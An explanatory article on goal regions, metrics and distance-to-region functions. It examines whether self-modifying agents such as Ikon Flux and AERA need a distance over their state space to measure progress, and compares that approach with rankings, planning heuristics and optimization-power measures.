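# Goals as regions of a state space, and the distance function a self-modifying agent uses to measure progress

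## States, goal regions and distances

In artificial intelligence, a goal region is a set of situations that count as success. An agent, meaning any system that chooses actions, has reached its goal when its situation belongs to the set. Membership is yes or no, so an agent outside the set usually also needs a way to tell whether its recent actions brought it closer. One line of research holds that this requires a distance defined over all the situations the agent can represent, and that the need is greatest for an agent that rewrites its own program. Other researchers reject the distance, want a different kind, or doubt that a fixed set of situations is the right starting point. Most of their shared vocabulary comes from planning theory and the mathematics of metric spaces.

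### States and dimensions

A state is a full description of everything the agent's model tracks at one moment. It might record a robot's position and heading, the arrangement of tiles in a sliding puzzle, or a helicopter's position and velocity. The state space is the set of all states the model can express. In *Problem Formulation*, part of a textbook on planning, LaValle (2020) writes x for a state and X for the state space, and uses a function f to describe actions, so that taking action u in state x produces the new state x′ = f(x, u).

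According to *State Spaces*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, a state should include enough to predict what each action will do and to decide whether the goal holds. It should leave out irrelevant facts, because they can turn a problem that efficient algorithms can solve into one they cannot. LaValle gives the example of a robot moving about France, whose state should not record whether certain light bulbs are on in China. Omissions can also limit what a robot can plan for. The state of Poole and Mackworth's parcel robot includes its location and the locations of the parcels, but not its battery level. This treats the battery as irrelevant, so the robot cannot plan around a flat battery.

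A dimension is one variable of the state description, and its values need not be numbers. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, from the same textbook, describes a robot that fetches coffee and mail for a person called Sam. Its state has five dimensions: which of four rooms the robot is in, whether it has coffee, whether Sam wants coffee, whether mail is waiting, and whether the robot has the mail. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states.

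### Goal regions

A goal region G is a subset of the state space X. Listing its members is rarely practical, so designers usually describe G in one of two shorter ways.

A goal region G can be described by a predicate, a function goal(s) that is true for states in G and false otherwise, or by a partly specified state. *State Spaces* gives the example of a video game in which the player burns fuel while collecting four coins on a grid. A state lists the player's two coordinates, the fuel left, and a true or false value for each coin. The goal of returning to position (1, 1) with every coin is written (1, 1, ?, t, t, t, t), where the question mark means that the remaining fuel does not matter. Since fuel runs from 0 to 20 in whole units, this describes 21 states. In the coffee example, the goal that Sam should no longer want coffee fixes one of the five dimensions and so picks out 32 of the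 64 states.

*Where do goals come from?* (2014) defines a goal as an equivalence set of world states (the agent is indifferent between its members) that the agent wants to achieve through its own action. This definition excludes a sunny day, which the agent cannot bring about, and also open-ended improvement, such as getting more reward. A goal region in the plain sense covers only what Poole and Mackworth call achievement goals, which concern the state at the end. It cannot capture a maintenance goal, such as staying off the stairs, which restricts every state the agent passes through, or a resource goal, which is a demand to use as little fuel or time as possible.

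Take a robot on a square floor, 10 metres by 10. Its state is a pair (x, y), the distances in metres from two adjoining walls, and its state space is the set of all such pairs with both numbers between 0 and 10. The robot stands at (4, 9). Its goal region is a square in the far corner, say a loading bay:

G = all (x, y) with 8 ≤ x ≤ 10 and 8 ≤ y ≤ 10.

A goal test is a yes-or-no check of whether the current state lies in the goal region. The second coordinate passes, since 9 is between 8 and 10, but the first coordinate, 4, fails. Both must pass, so the answer is no. The robot would get the same answer at (0, 0), in the opposite corner of the room, and at (7.99, 9), one centimetre from the edge of the bay.

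### Metrics

A metric is a rule that assigns a number to every pair of states and behaves as everyday distance does. LaValle (2020), in *Metric Spaces*, lists four conditions, which must hold for any states a, b and c:

- Nonnegativity: d(a, b) ≥ 0.
- Reflexivity: d(a, b) = 0 if and only if a = b.
- Symmetry: d(a, b) = d(b, a).
- Triangle inequality: d(a, b) + d(b, c) ≥ d(a, c).

Nonnegativity means that no distance is less than zero. Reflexivity (many mathematicians use that word for something weaker) means that if an agent finds a distance of zero between two states, it knows they are the same state. Symmetry means that the distance between two states is the same in both directions. The triangle inequality means that a stop at b never makes the trip from a to c shorter. It also lets an agent put limits on distances it has not computed. If a is 3 metres from b, and b is 2 metres from c,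 then a is at most 5 metres from c.

Many rules meet all four conditions, but meeting them does not by itself make a distance useful. On the robot's floor, one such rule is straight-line distance, the square root of (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)². Another takes the larger of the two coordinate differences. A third, which works on any set, assigns a distance of 1 between any two different states and 0 between a state and itself. Because it puts all different states equally far apart, it can't be used to tell which states are near each other.

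Two relaxed versions of a metric are common. A pseudometric keeps symmetry and the triangle inequality but allows different states to be at distance zero, which suits an agent that wants to ignore a variable such as leftover fuel. A quasimetric drops symmetry, so the distance from one state to another may differ from the distance back, as walking time does between the bottom and top of a hill.

The terms "pseudometric" and "quasimetric" are not always used in the same way. LaValle (2020), in *Pseudometrics*, uses "pseudometric" for any distance-like function that may break one of the metric conditions, including asymmetric functions. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) requires only that a quasimetric satisfy d(s, s) = 0 and the triangle inequality, so it also allows a distance of zero between different states.

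### The distance to a region

A metric compares two states, but the robot needs to compare a state with a whole set. The standard construction is the distance to the region:

d(x, G) = inf { d(x, g) : g in G }.

"Inf" is short for infimum, the largest number that none of the listed distances falls below. If G has a nearest point, the infimum is the distance to that point.

The robot at (4, 9) is 5 metres from the centre of the loading bay, (9, 9), and √(4² + 1²), or about 4.12, metres from the corner at (8, 8). The nearest point in the bay is (8, 9), straight ahead along the x-axis, so d(x, G) = 4 metres. For any position on this floor, d(x, G) is the square root of the sum of the squared shortfalls below 8 in each coordinate, where a coordinate of 8 or more has a shortfall of zero.

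The choice of metric can change which of two states is closer to the goal. Suppose a second robot is at (5, 5), 3 metres short of the bay in both coordinates, while the first is still at (4, 9). By straight-line distance, (5, 5) is about 4.24 metres from the bay, and (4, 9) is closer. By the larger-difference metric, (5, 5) is at distance 3 and (4, 9) is at distance 4, so (5, 5) is closer. Both metrics are zero at exactly the states in the bay, so they define the same goal region even though they rank these two states outside it differently.

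A state can be at distance zero from a goal region without being in it. If the bay were defined by strict inequalities, with x and y greater than 8, it would not include its near edges. A robot at (8, 9) would then be outside the bay, but the bay would contain points arbitrarily close to the robot, so the infimum of the distances would be zero. LaValle, in *Planning Algorithms*, makes the same point with the interval of numbers strictly between 0 and 1. The sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gets arbitrarily close to 0, but 0 is not in the interval.

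The lecture handout *Topology* gives the general rule that the distance from x to a set is zero exactly when x lies in the closure of the set, which is the set together with all its limit points. A set is closed if it contains all its limit points, so a distance of zero guarantees success only if the goal region is closed. The robot's bay is closed because it includes its edges.

### Three jobs for a goal

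It is easy to run together three things an agent might want from all this.

The simplest task is testing whether the agent has reached its goal, which the goal test does without a distance function. The test works in any state space, including one made of rooms and coffee cups, but it requires the true state. *State Spaces* lists among the assumptions of its search framework that the agent always knows what state it is in.

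Real sensors break that assumption, and so a robot may have to test success within a tolerance. Say the robot's position sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres. The robot is really at (8.05, 9), inside the bay, but the sensor reads (7.95, 9) and the plain test gives the wrong answer. A distance helps here because of an inequality that *Distance to a Subset*, another lecture handout, derives from the triangle inequality:

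|d(x, G) − d(y, G)| ≤ d(x, y).

A shift in position changes the distance to the region by no more than the size of the shift. A sensor error of at most 0.1 metres therefore changes the measured distance to the bay by at most that much. If the robot declares success whenever its reading is within 0.1 metres of the bay, it will never miss a real success, but it will accept some failures. For example, with a reading of (7.9, 9), the true position could be (7.8, 9), which is 0.2 metres short.

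If a false report of success is worse than a missed one, the designer can instead measure the distance from the reading to the floor outside the bay. If that distance is more than 0.1 metres, as it is for a reading of (8.2, 9), the robot is certainly inside. In both tests, the distance only has to be sensible near the edge of the region.

Measuring progress is much more demanding, because it concerns states that may be far from success. A progress measure is any number or ranking used to judge whether one state is nearer success than another. Distance to the goal region is a natural candidate. As the robot drives from (4, 9) to (5, 9), this distance falls from 4 metres to 3. But *Every Action Based Sensor* (2020) defines a progress measure relative to a plan, as how far the task is from completion if the agent follows that plan, and points out that progress in this sense can lead away from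 the goal before reaching it. This happens when a wall stands between the robot and the bay, and the way round it starts by taking the robot farther from the bay.

A distance can also meet every condition for a metric and still fail to measure progress. In the coffee example, let the distance between two states be the number of dimensions on which they differ, which is a metric. If the robot is in Sam's office with coffee, it needs one action to reach the goal, the delivery. If it is there without coffee, it needs four: walk to the coffee shop, pick up the coffee, walk back and deliver it. Yet both states are at distance 1 from the goal region, because only one dimension, Sam's wanting coffee, has the wrong value in each. This distance correctly identifies when the goal has been reached, but it stays at 1 until the coffee is delivered, so it can't guide the robot's choice of actions before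 then.

### Agents that change their own state space

A self-modifying agent can change its own program, including how it represents states and goals. *Self-Programming* (Nivel and Thórisson, 2009) describes a machine built from programs that produce or modify other programs. Its code also contains models of the machine and the world, including goals, and records of past, present and expected states. The programs can rewrite any of this code.

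The boundary between self-modification and ordinary learning is blurred. *Self-Programming = Learning about* (2011), an essay by Ben Goertzel, explains that learning already consists of changes to a system's internal state in response to its environment, and that nobody has a clean way to separate this "internal state" from the system's "programming". For questions about goals and distances, the changes that matter most are those that affect the variables the agent uses to describe states.

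The goal region is a subset of the state space X, and the metric is a function on pairs of members of X, so a designer who fixes X once can fix the other two once as well. If the robot itself adds battery charge as a third dimension, then (4, 9) is no longer a complete state, and the loading bay and the distance of 4 metres can't be used until there is a rule for extending them to the new space. Nivel and Thórisson's architecture produces new dimensions and lets old ones decay during normal operation.

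Four positions on what such an agent should use to judge its progress have emerged from rather different literatures:

- Nivel and Thórisson hold that a goal, as a set of regions in the state space, implies a distance function over that space, which the system has to maintain and revise along with the dimensions.
- In *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) the agent has a utility function, which gives each state a score, and it simply tries to reach a state with a higher score, with no distance between states.
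- Research on goal-reaching reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to reach whatever goal they receive, takes the distance to be the least cost of getting from one state to another, which Wang and colleagues show to be a quasimetric in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023).
- *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) disputes the starting point, on the ground that biological agents typically have no ground-truth state representation, because which representation suits them depends on the goal they are pursuing at the time.

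## The case for explicit goal regions and a distance in self-programming systems

The view that a goal implies a distance comes from work on machines that must handle situations their designers did not foresee. Nivel and Thórisson give the example of an alien waving its tentacles in front of a Mars rover's cameras. People on Earth would probably notice the alien, but the rover would ignore it until engineers uploaded new software. Nivel and Thórisson wanted a machine that could write its own new programs and set itself new missions.

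The designer of such a machine can't list in advance every variable that will matter, so the machine has to discover some dimensions of its state space itself. The machine also can't wait for a proof that each change to its program is an improvement. A proof would need a complete formal description of the problem and of the machine, including its hardware and operating system, which Nivel and Thórisson judged to be far beyond the formal methods of 2009. Their machine therefore has to experiment on itself, and it needs a way to tell whether an experiment went well.

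### Dimensions and distances in Ikon Flux

Nivel and Thórisson's architecture, Ikon Flux, consists of a programming language and an executive, the software that runs the programs. Each program waits for a certain pattern in memory, then writes new code or changes how strongly existing code and data influence the system.

A dimension in Ikon Flux is more abstract than a position or a battery charge. It combines the real number line with a "reference process", which can be any process in the system. The system places a piece of code or data on the dimension by rating how much that piece contributed to the success or failure of the process. If the floor robot used delivery to the loading bay as a reference process, its route planner would probably get a high rating and a program that listens for speech would get a low one. The state space therefore describes the machine's own code as well as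 the world around it.

Nivel and Thórisson move from goal regions to a distance function in a single sentence, giving its purpose as "to assess goal achievement". The programmer can supply a distance for the dimensions known at the start. For the rest, the system has to compute one by deriving new programs from a stock that the programmer provides. They do not require the distance to be symmetric or to obey the triangle inequality, and they do not explain how the system would recognise a bad distance function.

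They add that the dimensions and distance functions together form a topological space. A topology determines which sequences of states converge, but not how far apart two states are. The two metrics that rank (4, 9) and (5, 5) differently by closeness to the bay produce the same topology, so ranking those states requires a particular distance function.

Nivel and Thórisson define one distance themselves, for the system's basic drives, which they call "pregnances", a term from the mathematician René Thom. Hunger, for example, would be an object with an intensity, and its goal would be any state in which the intensity is lower than it is now. This goal region moves, because once the intensity has fallen, the goal becomes a lower level still. The distance from any piece of code or data to the drive is the time taken by the shortest chain of program rewrites, if one exists, that leads from it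 to a change in the drive's intensity.

Suppose the robot has a drive to recharge. If the shortest chain from seeing the charger to a fall in that drive takes 40 seconds, and the shortest chain from seeing the door takes 90 seconds, then seeing the charger is closer to satisfying the drive. This is a sensible progress measure, but it is not a metric on the state space. It is measured from a piece of code or data to an effect, and a path back may not exist or may take a different time. It also depends on what the system's programs can currently do, so a new program that shortens the chain reduces the distance even if nothing in the room has moved. The nearest standard idea is cost-to-go, the least total time or effort needed to reach a goal region from a given state.

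### Declaring a goal instead of sampling a reward

Nivel and Thórisson define goals as regions but say little about why an agent should have such goals. Swan, Nivel and colleagues (2022) argue for them in *The Road to General Intelligence*. They want machines that can do "work on command", which means responding at any time to a change in what the user wants done or avoided, while using everything learned on earlier jobs. For example, a factory system might be told to immediately stop assembling one product and start on another, with a new specification and a list of defects to avoid.

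Swan and colleagues think that reinforcement learning is badly suited to this. A reinforcement learning agent receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to maximize the total. Its designer may have a goal region in mind, but the agent learns about the region only by visiting states and seeing what reward they bring. Swan and colleagues argue that this makes training in the real world inherently unsafe, because the agent starts without knowing which states are bad. Training is also slow, and they cite an OpenAI system that needed 13,000 years of simulated experience to learn to manipulate a Rubik's Cube.

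Their other objection is that nobody can specify the right reward in advance. A household robot, for instance, would have to adapt to a family whose rules and preferences change as the children grow.

Their alternative gives the agent an explicit goal structure, which at time t is a set of triples:

G_t = { (S¹, T¹, R¹), (S², T², R²), … }

In each triple, S is a partial description of a state, T is a time interval and R is a positive or negative number. When the current state matches S during T, the agent has achieved a goal if R is positive or violated a constraint if R is negative. The reward at any moment is the sum of R over all matching triples.

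The floor robot might have two triples:

- Both coordinates between 8 and 10, from 0 to 60 seconds, value +10.
- Both coordinates between 0 and 2, at any time, value −50.

At 30 seconds, a robot at (9, 9) has achieved its goal and gets 10. At 70 seconds, it would get nothing there. At (1, 1) it violates the constraint and gets −50, and at (4, 9) it matches neither triple and gets 0. Neither description includes battery charge, so the charge doesn't affect whether the robot matches. Most importantly for Swan and colleagues, the robot can read both triples before it moves, so it can find out that the corner is forbidden without driving into it.

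Ordinary reinforcement learning is then a special case, in which G_t is either empty or holds a single triple of the current state, the current instant and a reward. An agent restricted this way never knows ahead of time where or when a reward might come.

The user can change G at any time, but the agent can't. What the agent can change is M, its model of how the world responds to actions. To choose an action, it looks for the one with the highest value of q*:

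q*(s, a, t | G, M) = Σ p(s′, t′ | s, a, t) × [ R(t′) + max q*(s′, a′, t′ | G, M) ]

Here p is the probability, according to M, that taking action a in state s at time t leads to state s′ at time t′. R(t′) is the reward that G gives on arrival, and the maximum is over the next action a′. q* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards.

This already gives the robot a progress measure without defining a distance between states. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, acts once a second and stays in the bay once it arrives. Starting from (4, 9) at time 0, it arrives after 4 seconds and collects 10 at every step from 4 to 60, which makes 570. Starting from (7, 9), it arrives after 1 second and collects 600. The second total is higher because the robot reaches the bay sooner.

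The case for declared regions seems good where the user can describe success in terms the agent already understands. It is weaker as a case against rewards in general, because a designer can also show the agent the reward function as a formula. Swan and colleagues acknowledge that some model-based systems work this way, but reply that the agent must still search for the states where the formula gives the highest value. A declared region spares the agent that search, though it must still find a route into the region.

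Swan and colleagues present this extension of reinforcement learning only as a teaching device. Their proposal, Semantically Closed Learning, also uses goal regions but represents them differently.

### Regions as types, and a state space that changes

In Semantically Closed Learning, a system learns a language for describing its world, interprets that language to make predictions and choose actions, and repairs the interpretation when a prediction fails. The system describes regions of the state space with refinement types, which are data types with a condition that their values must meet. For example, the type "pair of positions in metres" with the condition "both between 8 and 10" describes the loading bay.

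The system's knowledge consists of rules that map one region to another. A rule has the form

(A, P_A, f) → (B, P_B)

where A and B are types, P_A and P_B are conditions on them, and f is a function from A to B. The rule guarantees that if an input meets P_A, the output will meet P_B. The robot might have a rule for driving 1 metre along the x-axis. Its function is f(x, y) = (x + 1, y), its input condition is that x lies between 0 and 9, and its output condition is that x lies between 1 and 10.

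Running the rule forwards makes predictions, and running it backwards turns a goal into a subgoal. To be in the bay after the move, the robot must start the move with x between 7 and 9 and y still between 8 and 10. Applying the rule backwards three more times gives x ranges of 6 to 8, 5 to 7 and 4 to 6. The robot at (4, 9) is in the last of these regions, so four moves will take it to the bay. The chain of regions ranks states by the number of moves left, again without anyone having to define a distance.

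Types also prevent the system from mixing up unlike quantities. Swan and colleagues mention NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in 1999 because of an invalid conversion between two representations of impulse. The same strictness makes it harder to justify a single distance over the whole state space. To combine a gap of 3 metres with a 20 per cent shortfall in battery charge, the robot needs a rule for weighing metres against charge, and the types alone don't provide one.

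The system starts with dimensions for its sensors and actuators, and it can add others while running. Swan and colleagues describe a mobile robot whose gripper closes on an object, which then moves when the robot moves. The system learns a rule for this, with the precondition that the gripper was close to the object and then closed. It also adds a synthetic dimension to its state space, a variable it invents for itself, meaning roughly "the gripper has grabbed the object". When the robot plans to carry the object somewhere, it can treat "grabbed" as a state to reach and leave the details of grasping to lower-level rules. The system can also delete the dimensions that have been irrelevant the longest.

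A system can also use the relations it invents to express goals. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022), in *The Holon System*, compare their approach with an earlier definition of a goal as a constraint on the values of a state variable over a time interval. They want a goal language that can also express relations the system has synthesised for itself, which its designer could not have known about. A user could then tell a robot to keep hold of an object until noon, even if the robot had no variable for holding when it left the factory.

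### What the distances measure

*The Road to General Intelligence* uses distance mostly to judge the system's own knowledge. The system tests whether it has reached a goal by matching the current state against a description, as in the triples.

One use of a region and a distance is to set the system's confidence in its predictions. When the system learns a rule from examples, it encloses the inputs it has seen in a convex polytope, which is a flat-sided shape with no dents or holes. It interpolates for inputs inside the polytope, since they lie among the examples, and extrapolates for inputs outside it. Its confidence in an extrapolation falls as the input gets farther from the polytope.

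Suppose the robot has learned how its wheels behave from runs with x between 2 and 6 and y between 7 and 10. It starts at (4, 9), inside this rectangle, and drives to the edge of the loading bay at (8, 9). Its distance to the goal region falls from 4 metres to 0, while its distance to the rectangle rises from 0 to 2 metres. The distance to the rectangle is useful because it shows that the robot is leaving the area it knows, but it would be a very poor measure of progress towards the bay.

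For inputs inside the polytope, Swan and colleagues suggest an optional refinement based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an input is compared with past ones:

d(a) = √( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) )

Here μ is the average of the past inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each component of the input varies and how the components vary together. If the robot's past positions had a standard deviation of 1 metre in x and 0.5 metres in y, with no correlation, then a position 1 metre from the average along x would be at distance 1, and one 1 metre away along y would be at distance 2, because the past positions varied less in that direction.

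Swan and colleagues make the likelihood of a prediction inversely proportional to this distance, and multiply it by the reliability of the rule and the likelihood of the inputs. Taken literally, this makes the likelihood infinite at the average, so a working system would need a cap or a slightly different formula. One advantage of the Mahalanobis distance for an agent with many kinds of dimension is that dividing by the spread removes the units, so metres and battery charge can go into the same sum. But the relative weight of each dimension then depends on what the robot has experienced, which may have little to do with how hard it is to reach a goal.

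The system also uses distance to measure novelty. It spends some of its effort looking for new rules before anything has gone wrong, alternating between refining what it knows and exploring. It judges the novelty of a proposed rule or type by its distance from the closest point in the existing set of rules. This distance is calculated the same way as the distance to a goal region, with the territory the rules cover in place of the goal. While exploring, though, the system favours proposals that are far away.

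These distances can affect the choice of plan indirectly. The system picks plans mainly by their likelihood of success, and cancels the current plan if its likelihood drops below a threshold. Predictions would be less reliable for a plan that takes the robot far outside its experience, so the system would tend to choose a more familiar one. The likelihood is an estimate of whether a plan will work, and it can stay the same while the robot gets most of the way to its goal.

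Swan and colleagues come closest to a distance for measuring progress when they say that the system, as it refines its knowledge, should favour rules that "tend to move towards goal states". This description is qualitative, and they do not define "towards". A distance to the goal region would define it, as would q*, or the number of moves left in a backward chain of regions.

### The argument for a distance, premise by premise

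Taken together, the two works suggest the following argument. Neither sets it out in this form.

1. An agent in an open-ended world must be able to change its own program, including the dimensions of its state space. (Argued.)
2. Its goals should be explicit regions of that space, which it can inspect before acting. (Argued.)
3. It must be able to measure progress as well as test for success. (Argued in part.)
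4. Measuring progress requires a distance function over the state space. (Assumed.)
5. No designer can supply that function in advance for dimensions that do not exist yet. (Argued.)

It follows that the agent must compute its own distance functions and revise them as its dimensions change.

The rover example and the impracticality of describing everything beforehand support premise 1. They are convincing for agents that face real novelty, but many useful agents don't face any. A designer who can list the relevant variables in advance doesn't need the rest of the argument.

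Premise 2 depends on the argument against sampled rewards. Nivel and Thórisson adopt the definition of a goal as a set of regions without arguing for it, so most of the support comes from the later book.

Nivel and Thórisson use control theory to support premise 3. Engineers can trust a system that rewrites itself only if its evolution is observable and controllable, so the system needs models that define procedures for measuring progress. The rejection of proof strengthens this point, because an agent that can't prove a rewrite will help has to judge it by its effects, and it learns very little from a goal test that returns "no" both before and after the rewrite. The agent therefore needs some measure of progress, but this argument doesn't show that the measure must be a distance.

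The argument depends most on premise 4, which has the least support. Nivel and Thórisson say that having regions "implies" a distance, without further argument. On a literal reading, the distance is for assessing whether the agent has achieved its goal. A goal test is enough for that, or at most a distance near the edge of the region if the sensors are noisy.

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, a later architecture from the same line of work that doesn't use a distance function. An AERA goal is a desired fact with a time interval. A small program called a goal monitor collects evidence for and against the fact until the deadline, then declares success or failure according to the piece of evidence with the highest likelihood.

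Before a goal's deadline, AERA estimates how likely it is to reach the goal, based on the reliability of the models used to derive it. A model's reliability is its number of correct predictions divided by its total number of predictions plus one, so a model that has been right 9 times out of 9 scores 0.9. If AERA derived a subgoal through a chain of three such models, the subgoal's basic likelihood is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. AERA then adjusts this figure for any predictions that it will reach the desired state by other means, and multiplies the result by the goal's urgency to decide how much attention to give the goal. These calculations don't require a distance between states.

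Premise 4 has a better justification than the one Nivel and Thórisson give. An agent that works on command keeps getting new goals. A score attached to one goal is useless once the user replaces that goal, but an agent that has learned a distance between states can use it to compute the distance to any region the user names. If the robot's bay moves to another corner, the robot can use the same metric and take the smallest distance to the new square, without learning a new measure of progress.

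A good world model has the same advantage, however. Swan and colleagues keep M separate from G so that the agent can apply everything it knows to a new goal immediately, by planning again. The choice between a distance and a planner then seems to depend on computing time. Looking up a distance may be quick, while planning far ahead in a large model may take longer than the agent has. Speed would be a practical reason to use a distance, but defining goals as regions does not itself require one.

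Swan and colleagues also criticize reward functions and warn against relying on a proxy for the desired states. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A distance to the goal region is also a proxy if the agent acts to reduce it, so the warning applies to it too. For example, a robot that only shortened its straight-line distance to the bay would get stuck if there were a wall in front of it.

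Premise 5 is fairly secure if premise 4 holds, because nobody can say how much a difference along an unknown variable should count. But the agent has to choose among possible distance functions, and it needs a standard for choosing. In Ikon Flux the drives are the obvious candidate, since Nivel and Thórisson call them the ultimate standard for measuring the system's utility. A distance function would then be good if it helped the system satisfy its drives. Nivel and Thórisson do not describe a procedure for comparing distance functions in this way.

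### What the researchers have built

Ikon Flux is working software that Nivel and Thórisson began developing in 1998. In 2005 they used it to build Loki, which controlled the stage machinery for live theatre in Paris. Loki adjusted to the actors and the director during rehearsals and ran unsupervised during shows, for a total of 20 days. It held about 300,000 objects in memory on average.

This is decent evidence that software of this kind can adapt in real time without breaking down in front of an audience, but we can learn little from it about distances. Nivel and Thórisson report no formal evaluation, which they attribute to time and money pressures, and they do not describe any distance function that Loki computed itself. They also protected a significant part of Loki's starting code from change, including its drives.

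AERA has a more carefully documented demonstration. Nivel and colleagues built a prototype, S1, that learned by watching two people hold an interview through avatars in a virtual room. It then took over either role, combining speech and gesture. In a pilot experiment, the interviewer asked the other person to pick up and move coloured cubes and spheres. In the main experiment, the interviewer got the other person to talk about objects on the table in an interview about recycling.

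For the pilot, the programmers gave S1 a few commands, such as grabbing and pointing, and the dimensions of its input, such as the type and colour of an object. Across the two experiments, they also gave it only a few top-level goals. One was to please the interviewer. The test for this goal took the simplest form, checking whether the interviewer had said "thank you" or asked a new question. AERA can also model its own operation to control itself, but S1 did not use this ability.

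The status of Semantically Closed Learning is less clear. Swan and colleagues give a reference architecture and what they call a "minimal yet concrete technical design" for how a system would build and maintain its own rules, but they report no experiment with the rule-learning methods that use distance. Steunebrink and colleagues say they have designed and implemented a system called Holon on these principles, but their short paper contains no experimental results and does not mention a distance function.

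## The case that no distance between states is needed

The least supported premise in the argument for a distance is that an agent can't measure progress without one. Several writers use goal regions or rankings of states without a distance between them. An agent can check whether a state is in the goal region without a distance, and to see whether it is making progress, it only has to know which of two states ranks higher.

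### Progress as an ordering

In *Draft introduction to optimization*, Alex Altair (2023) says that any two states in a ranking must be comparable. Ties are allowed, and if z ranks above y and y above x, then z must rank above x. A system makes progress when its state moves up the ranking. Altair adds that this requires no notion of how much better one state is than another.

Any utility function orders states by their scores. The agent in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* uses only this ordering, because it tries to reach a state with a higher score. Many utility functions give the same ordering. For example, as the floor robot drives from (4, 9) to the edge of the loading bay, its distance to the bay in metres goes from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0. The squares of these distances, 16, 9, 4, 1 and 0, rank the five positions the same way, so a robot that always moves to the best-ranked neighbouring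 position would take the same route with either measure.

A goal region by itself sorts states into only two ranks, inside and outside. Altair's example is a rocket that should bring samples back to Earth from another planet. States with the samples safely on Earth rank at the top, and nearly all others tie. He deliberately gives no credit to a state for leading to a better one, so samples waiting in the rocket rank no higher than samples that blew up after launch. This ranks states by how good they are, but to measure progress before it reaches the goal, the robot needs to rank them by how close they are to being good.

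### Rankings that guide a search

Planning programs have long used the second kind. In greedy best-first search, the program keeps a list of states it has found but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the state with the lowest value of a heuristic function h and adds the states one action away to the list, until it finds a goal state. Only the order of the h values affects the search. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) notes that if the state space is finite, the program finds a plan whenever one exists.

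In *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023) prove exactly when a search explores only states on the optimal plan it returns. At every round, the listed state on that plan must rank strictly ahead of all the other listed states. The search never has to rank states on the plan against each other, so in greedy search the h value could even rise from (4, 9) to (5, 9), as long as (5, 9) still ranked ahead of the other listed states. Choosing the next move therefore requires less than measuring progress, for which the robot must compare its present state with its earlier ones.

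A greedy search can choose a slow route even when it uses the exact time remaining from each state. Suppose one move takes 10 seconds and leaves the robot 1 second from the bay, while another takes 1 second and leaves it 2 seconds away. The search picks the first move, for a total of 11 seconds instead of 3, because it compares only the remaining times and ignores how long each move takes.

Another argument for learning a ranking is practical. A program that learns the correct cost of every state on its example plans can still give a misleadingly low value to a state just off them. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) illustrates this with a small task in which a heuristic trained on costs fits the example plan perfectly, but greedy search is slower with it than with a heuristic trained on rankings. Adding the correct costs of off-plan states would fix the problem, but finding those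 costs requires solving the planning problem from each of those states. In experiments by Chrestien and colleagues on eight kinds of problem, training on rankings always worked better.

These results make a good case that a search can do without exact distances to the goal, but Chrestien and colleagues point out that computing a perfect ranking is as hard as solving the planning problem. The program also still needs a goal test, because a learned ranking doesn't indicate when the search has reached the goal.

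Ordering the states is no longer enough when the program must guarantee the lowest-cost plan. A*, the standard algorithm for this, ranks each state by the cost so far plus h, so the size of h matters. The usual guarantee requires that h never exceed the true remaining cost, which a ranking alone can't ensure. If cost is metres driven, the robot's straight-line distance meets this condition, but the squared distance doesn't, since it gives 16 at a point 4 metres from the bay. *LeanPlan* (2026) has language models write heuristics together with machine-checked proofs of this bound.

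### Optimization power

An ordering can also produce numbers if the agent has some way to measure how large a set of states is. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed this as a way to judge how strongly a mind, or any other process, has steered the world towards what it prefers. The recipe is to find the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, then take minus the logarithm to base 2:

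OP(x) = −log₂ ( size of the set of states ranked at least as high as x / size of the state space )

The result is in bits, and each extra bit means a target half as large.

If the robot reaches the bay, which covers 4 of the floor's 100 square metres, it scores −log₂(0.04), or about 4.6 bits. If it stops anywhere else, it scores 0 bits, because all failures rank equally last, so every state is at least as good as the one it reached.

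A finer ordering changes this. Suppose the robot ranks positions by how close they are to the bay. The positions at least as close as (4, 9) cover the bay, two strips measuring 4 metres by 2, and a quarter-circle of radius 4, about 32.6 square metres in all. Repeating the calculation along the route gives:

| Position | Share of floor at least as close to the bay | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 9) | 32.6% | 1.62 |
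| (5, 9) | 23.1% | 2.12 |
| (6, 9) | 15.1% | 2.72 |
| (7, 9) | 8.8% | 3.51 |
| (8, 9) | 4.0% | 4.64 |

Altair calls the difference between two such figures relative optimization. The first metre adds 0.5 bits and the last about 1.1, although the robot drives equally far each time. The bits measure how rare the remaining better positions are, and that rarity has no fixed relation to the work left.

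The numbers also depend on the measure. Square metres seem a natural choice for a floor, but the robot could count map cells instead. Suppose its map has cells 1 metre wide outside the bay and 10 centimetres wide inside it, where the robot must park precisely. With 96 cells outside and 400 inside, the bay makes up about 81 per cent of the state space, and reaching it is worth only 0.3 bits. The floor, the bay and the ordering are unchanged, so an agent that redraws its own map could change its score without moving.

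*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. If the floor sloped so that an unpowered robot would roll into the bay half the time, reaching the bay would score 1 bit. This makes the score less dependent on the map, but someone has to supply the distribution. One commenter on the essay objected that working out the default is nearly the whole problem, since it amounts to knowing which outcomes are hard to reach.

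Yudkowsky's measure deliberately leaves out difficulty. A reader complained that it would count climbing a single hill the same as finding the highest of many peaks. Yudkowsky answered that he was not trying to describe the space relative to one way of searching it. A solution has different neighbours for a human designer than for natural selection, which has to work through small changes in DNA. This is an argument against using a single distance for every agent. The argument is weaker against a distance specific to one agent, though an agent that rewrites its search method would also change which states are neighbours.

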